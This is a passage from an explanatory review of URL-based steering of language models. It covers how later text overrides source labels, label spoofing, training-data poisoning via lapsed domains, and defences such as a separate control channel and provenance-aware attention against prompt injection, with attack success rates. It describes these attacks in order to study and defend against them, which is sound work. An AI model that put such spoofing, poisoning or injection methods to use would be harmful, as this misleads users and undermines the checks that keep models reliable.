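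The test would need many prompts. With 1,000 prompts per condition and shares near 50%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if the results are independent. Comparing that difference across two models raises the standard error to about 3.2 points, so the test could easily miss an advantage of less than six points.

If ordinary tuning removed the steering, researchers could add tuning examples that have a URL in the prompt and a response in that site's style. Castillo and colleagues did something similar for their own control signals, adding 140 million tokens of steered examples to 396 million tokens of ordinary tuning data. Comparing chat models tuned with and without such examples would show whether the examples preserve URL steering and whether they make the models worse at following requests.

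## How the steering is overridden, misled or faked

A source URL reaches the model as ordinary text at the start of the input, so later text can outweigh it, and anyone who writes the prompt can supply a false one. The URL's effect also depends on what the model learned about the site in training, which changes if the site's content in the training data changes.

### How long a URL's influence lasts

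The averaging account, in which a few forum-like sentences can cancel out a Wikipedia URL, also gives a rough idea of how long the URL's influence lasts. Suppose the URL points to source $a$ but the text after it is typical of source $b$. Ignoring the effect of earlier words on later ones, each token $x$ shifts the logarithm of the odds toward $b$ by an average of

$$D = \sum_x p(x \mid b)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid b)}{p(x \mid a)}$$

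If the URL alone makes $a$ $r$ times as likely as $b$, the text cancels this advantage after about

$$n = \frac{\log r}{D}$$

tokens. With the invented values $r = 1{,}000$ and $D = 0.1$, that takes 69 tokens, or about 50 words. A URL that favored $a$ by a million to one would last only twice as long, because $n$ depends on the logarithm of $r$. In a real model the influence may fade more slowly, since Bigelow and colleagues found that each further example adds less evidence than the one before.

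The opposing text can come from the model's own output as well as from a hostile user. If random sampling puts a rude joke into an encyclopedia article, the joke becomes evidence that the text is from a forum, which affects everything the model generates after it. Chat models have a similar weakness. Castillo and colleagues cite the drift in chat models' behavior over long conversations as a sign of how strongly context affects them.

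Guidance can't do much once this has happened, because the difference it multiplies is small when the text has already settled the source.

The toxicity test at Princeton and the GPT-4o test at EPFL used texts of at most 128 tokens, so neither shows whether the effect lasts for a whole page. Researchers could find out by having a model write long texts with a URL before the prompt and measuring, at each position, how much removing the URL changes the model's prediction of the next token.

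### Repeating a claim from a weak source

Schuster and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that text can outweigh a source label, although the 13 instruction-tuned models they tested weren't trained with URLs. When two tables disagreed, most of the models favored government agencies and newspapers over individuals. The researchers then repeated the table from the weaker source, a social media user, and left the government agency's table unchanged.

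When the social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over the government's. The second copy contained no new information, but it moved the models' preference by an average of 30.0 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users moved it by 33.9 points. When a single copy appeared under both users' names, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favored the government's claim. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, and only slightly to the number of sources behind it.

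Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original gave without one. If $P$ is the original model's distribution over the answers and $Q$ is the copy's, the loss was

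$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{once}} \,\|\, Q_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{once}} \,\|\, Q_{\text{repeated}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term preserves the original source preferences, and the second penalizes changes caused by repetition.

This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government agency disagreed with a social media user. The group had trained the model only on newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. But they tested it on only one small model, and they acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also work in a setting this simple.

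These results don't carry over directly to a URL that steers a model's own writing. In this experiment, the model had to choose between two labeled claims in the prompt, whereas a source prefix applies to the document the model is continuing, and there may be no competing claim. Repetition also has a different meaning when a model is continuing a document. A phrase that has already occurred twice on a page is more likely to occur again, so a base model that repeats it may be predicting the page correctly. The 30-point shift therefore doesn't measure how much repetition would weaken a URL's effect, but it gives some reason to doubt that a reputable domain name would stop a model from continuing a falsehood that the prompt states several times.

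### Nothing checks who wrote the label

Spoofing means supplying a source label that doesn't match the text's origin or quality. Strictly speaking, all steering with URLs does this, because a prompt that a user puts under en.wikipedia.org didn't come from Wikipedia. This is harmless when the user knows the label is false, but it becomes a problem when someone else relies on the label, or when the person who controls it wants toxic or unreliable text.

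The model can't tell from the URL alone whether it really belongs to the text, because the tokens are the same whether software recorded the address while downloading the page or a stranger typed it. Training doesn't teach the model to detect false URLs either, because URL-conditioned models are trained only on pages with their real addresses.

Software could compare the text's probability under the claimed domain with its probability under others, as the CTRL paper did to trace texts to likely sources. A much lower probability under the claimed domain would be suspicious. But a good imitation would pass, because the comparison only measures how closely the text resembles the site's writing. Grover could already imitate particular news outlets in 2019. Nobody has reported testing whether a slightly misspelled domain name steers a model as well as the real one.

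A false label can also mislead models that read other people's text. Invented names were enough to change the answers in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, so someone would presumably benefit from attributing a claim to an official-sounding agency even if the agency didn't exist.

Who can forge a label depends partly on its format. The EPFL models mark metadata with special tokens, which an application can prevent a user's text from producing, but a user can type MeCo's "URL:" like any other text. Even if only the application could write the markers, the user's text could still outweigh the label, because both enter the model in the same sequence of tokens.

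### When a domain changes hands

A label can be correctly attached and still mislead, because the site's content may have changed. If a share $\epsilon$ of the training pages from domain $c$ comes from a new owner, the model learns a mixture:

$$p(x \mid c) = (1-\epsilon)\, p_{\text{old}}(x) + \epsilon\, p_{\text{new}}(x)$$

For a small site, $\epsilon$ can be large even if the new pages are a negligible part of the corpus. If a domain contributes 50 pages from its old owner and 50 from its new one, half of what the model learns about it comes from the new owner. The same 50 pages would hardly change what the model associates with Wikipedia. But a model probably learns little about such a small site and relies more on the words in its name.

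In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how easily an outsider could gain control of training data by buying lapsed domains. They examined ten datasets whose publishers distribute lists of image addresses instead of the images. Users have to download the images later, and by then a domain may have a new owner.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain from two locations in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as available if all four lookups failed and a registrar was offering it for sale. With \$1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. Attacks in earlier research had often needed to alter only 0.01% of the data, but they also changed the captions, which a domain buyer can't do.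 The group knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

These percentages don't apply to the text used for URL-conditioned models. Common Crawl stores copies of the pages it visits, so buying a domain afterwards doesn't change the stored text. But if a domain changed hands before the crawl, the new owner's pages enter the corpus under the same domain name. Quality filters may remove obvious spam but would probably keep well-written falsehoods.

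Collaborative sites can carry false text without changing owner. Volunteers undo vandalism on Wikipedia within a few minutes on average, according to Carlini and colleagues, but a stored copy keeps any vandalism present when it was made. An edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in the copy. To protect against well-timed edits, Carlini and colleagues recommend copying pages in a random order, or including an edit only after moderators have had time to reverse it.

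For the image datasets, they recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets had adopted this by the time of the paper. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the dataset's makers indexed it, but not whether the site still had its original owner at that time, so it wouldn't correct a misleading domain label in a text corpus.

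Source labels might also limit the damage from false pages. A URL-conditioned model may associate these pages mostly with their domain, whereas a standard model has no label to connect them to. That would protect users who choose other domains but expose those who choose the corrupted one. The studies of URL-conditioned models described here haven't tested this.

### A control channel that text can't write to

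Castillo and colleagues tried to stop text from overriding the control signal by processing the signal in a separate encoder. Their main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters, divided between this encoder and a decoder that generates the text. The decoder receives the encoder's output at every layer but sends nothing back, so words in the prompt can't alter that output.

The signal describes upcoming text instead of naming a source. To prepare the training data, the group divided documents into segments of about 256 tokens and used another language model to find which of 844 features each segment contained. They gave the encoder some features that were present and some that were absent. Training rewarded the decoder for using the signal to predict the segment.

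The group also made earlier text less useful for prediction by cutting documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joining the pieces to continuations from elsewhere. After such a join, the control signal is still accurate, but the preceding text is a poor guide to what follows.

To test the steering, they asked the model to work a concept into answers to unrelated questions. When the concept was loans and mortgages, for instance, Mancelle-3B explained the price of Kobe beef by comparing it to the balance on a corporate loan. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept. Unsteered replies scored about 0.3.

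Three kinds of attack then tried to remove the concept by adding something after the question. In the first, a language model repeatedly revised a counter-instruction. In the second, reinforcement learning trained an attacker to write one. The third had access to the model's internals and optimized four input vectors that need not correspond to real words. The table shows the average score for 50 concepts before and after each attack:

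| Model and steering method | Revised counter-instruction | Trained attacker | Optimized vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT, instruction in the prompt | 0.45 → 0.34 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.40 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT with extra training, instruction in the prompt | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, instruction in the prompt | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |

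The group tuned Pythia-2.8B-SFT on the same ordinary conversations as Mancelle-3B. For the version with extra training, they added Mancelle-3B's steered conversations and put the steering instruction in the prompt.

Before any attack, Mancelle-3B and Qwen expressed the concept about equally strongly. A written counter-instruction then removed almost all of Qwen's steering but very little of Mancelle-3B's. However, Qwen's text was more fluent, scoring 1.57 out of 2 without an attack, compared with 0.97 for Mancelle-3B.

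The version of Pythia with extra training is the most informative comparison, because it shows how much training on the steered conversations achieves without a separate channel. Its steering was stronger than Mancelle-3B's before the attacks and after the revised counter-instruction, but weaker against the trained attacker, and the optimized vectors removed most of it. A separate channel seems to help most against determined attacks, while extra training may be enough against simpler ones. Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison favors Pythia, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing, while the sources of Mancelle-3B's signals differed between the two.

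Pythia and Mancelle-3B also differ in their pretraining, so the group compared Mancelle-400M with an ordinary decoder of nearly the same size, trained on the same data. Without an attack, Mancelle-400M scored 1.51 for the concept. The ordinary model scored 0.76 with an instruction in the prompt and 0.93 with separate fine-tuning for each concept. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

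This comparison shows stronger steering more clearly than greater robustness. The ordinary model kept a similar share of its score, but its steering was weaker to begin with. Mancelle-400M also did worse on general tests. It scored 23% on ARC-Easy, about the same as guessing, while the ordinary model scored 36%.

Cutting and rejoining the documents doesn't seem to explain the robustness. In another test with small models, it made Mancelle's steering 12% stronger at the highest setting, but models trained with and without it resisted the revised counter-instruction about equally well. Castillo and colleagues suspect that models this small follow instructions too poorly for the attack to reveal a difference.

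Text can still affect the steering signal. When nobody supplies a signal, the model predicts one from what it has written so far, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to influence this prediction. Mancelle-3B was attacked only at the highest steering strength, where the supplied features entirely replace the predicted ones. At half that strength, the concept score was only 0.37, barely above that of unsteered text. Partial steering, in which the text and the user both contribute to the signal, therefore hasn't really been tested under attack.

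The channel protects against hostile text, but apparently not against an attacker who can change the model's internal activations. Subtracting a direction associated with the concept removed up to 39% of Mancelle-3B's concept score while the model kept at least 80% of its fluency. Under the same conditions, prompted Qwen lost 11% of its concept score.

### Marking where each piece of text came from

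A second design labels every token with its origin. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) addresses indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in a web page or email as if its user had written them. Its provenance-aware transformers distinguish text from the operator, the model, the user and outside sources. The application assigns these labels based on how the text arrived, not its content.

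The labels change the model's attention weights. For the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the score before softmax becomes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,r_j}$$

The first term is the usual score, calculated from two vectors of length $d$. The second depends only on the origins $r_i$ and $r_j$. It starts out strongly negative when $i$ belongs to the model or the user and $j$ comes from outside. A value of −10, for example, would multiply the outside token's weight by about 0.00005 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

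Zhang and colleagues added this mechanism to existing models and tuned them. The table shows how often injected instructions succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The first test resembles the tuning data, and the other three use different tasks and styles of attack.

| Version | Similar to tuning data | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
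| Original model | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Same tuning, no origin labels | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-aware | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |

Tuning alone accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks on this model. The difference on DataSentinel is less impressive than it looks, because the percentages are consistent with only 58 attacks, five of which succeeded against the model without origin labels. The benefit of the labels is clearer for Mistral-7B, where the success rate on PI-Attack was 17.8% with tuning alone and 0.03% with labels. The mechanism also resisted attack text optimized by an automated search with full access to the Llama model. The search succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% against the original model.

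A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues labelled only the injected instruction as outside text in the data for the final tuning stage, and treated the document around it as trusted. An application that labels text by origin can't separate the two, because both arrive on the same page. It would have to label the whole page as outside text, and the model would then suppress the useful parts too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate outside content as completely as injected instructions. They report that the tuned Llama model answered ordinary requests about as well as the original, but those requests don't test whether it can still use a retrieved page.

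They note that the design could have more than four labels. An application might use separate labels for different kinds of website and let the model use some outside pages but not others. The labels would then be more like source prefixes, except that the writer of a page couldn't change its label by typing another one.

### Why a protected label can still be false

A separate channel stops text from changing the label, but the application still has to set the label correctly. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change how the application assigns origins, so the low attack success rates they report depend on correct labels. If the application marked a hostile page as trusted, the mechanism wouldn't suppress it.

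Even an accurate record of a page's origin may be a poor guide to its quality. The URL is correct for a vandalized Wikipedia article, and for a page that a new owner posts on a lapsed domain. If developers knew when a domain changed owners, recording when the crawler fetched each page would help them tell the old owner's pages from the new owner's, but they would still have to judge which pages deserved trust.

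Mancelle's signal describes the features that the text should have, not its origin. The model can produce those features whether or not its claims are true. In the mortgage example, the model also wrote that Kobe beef typically comes from Argentina, although it comes from Japan. With weak steering, it named Brazil and Argentina, so the strong signal neither caused nor prevented the error.

The protection also depends on who controls the channel. If a company sets it, customers will have trouble overriding the company's choice with their own text, even when they have a good reason to. Nothing in the design prevents customers who set the channel themselves from choosing the features of toxic text.
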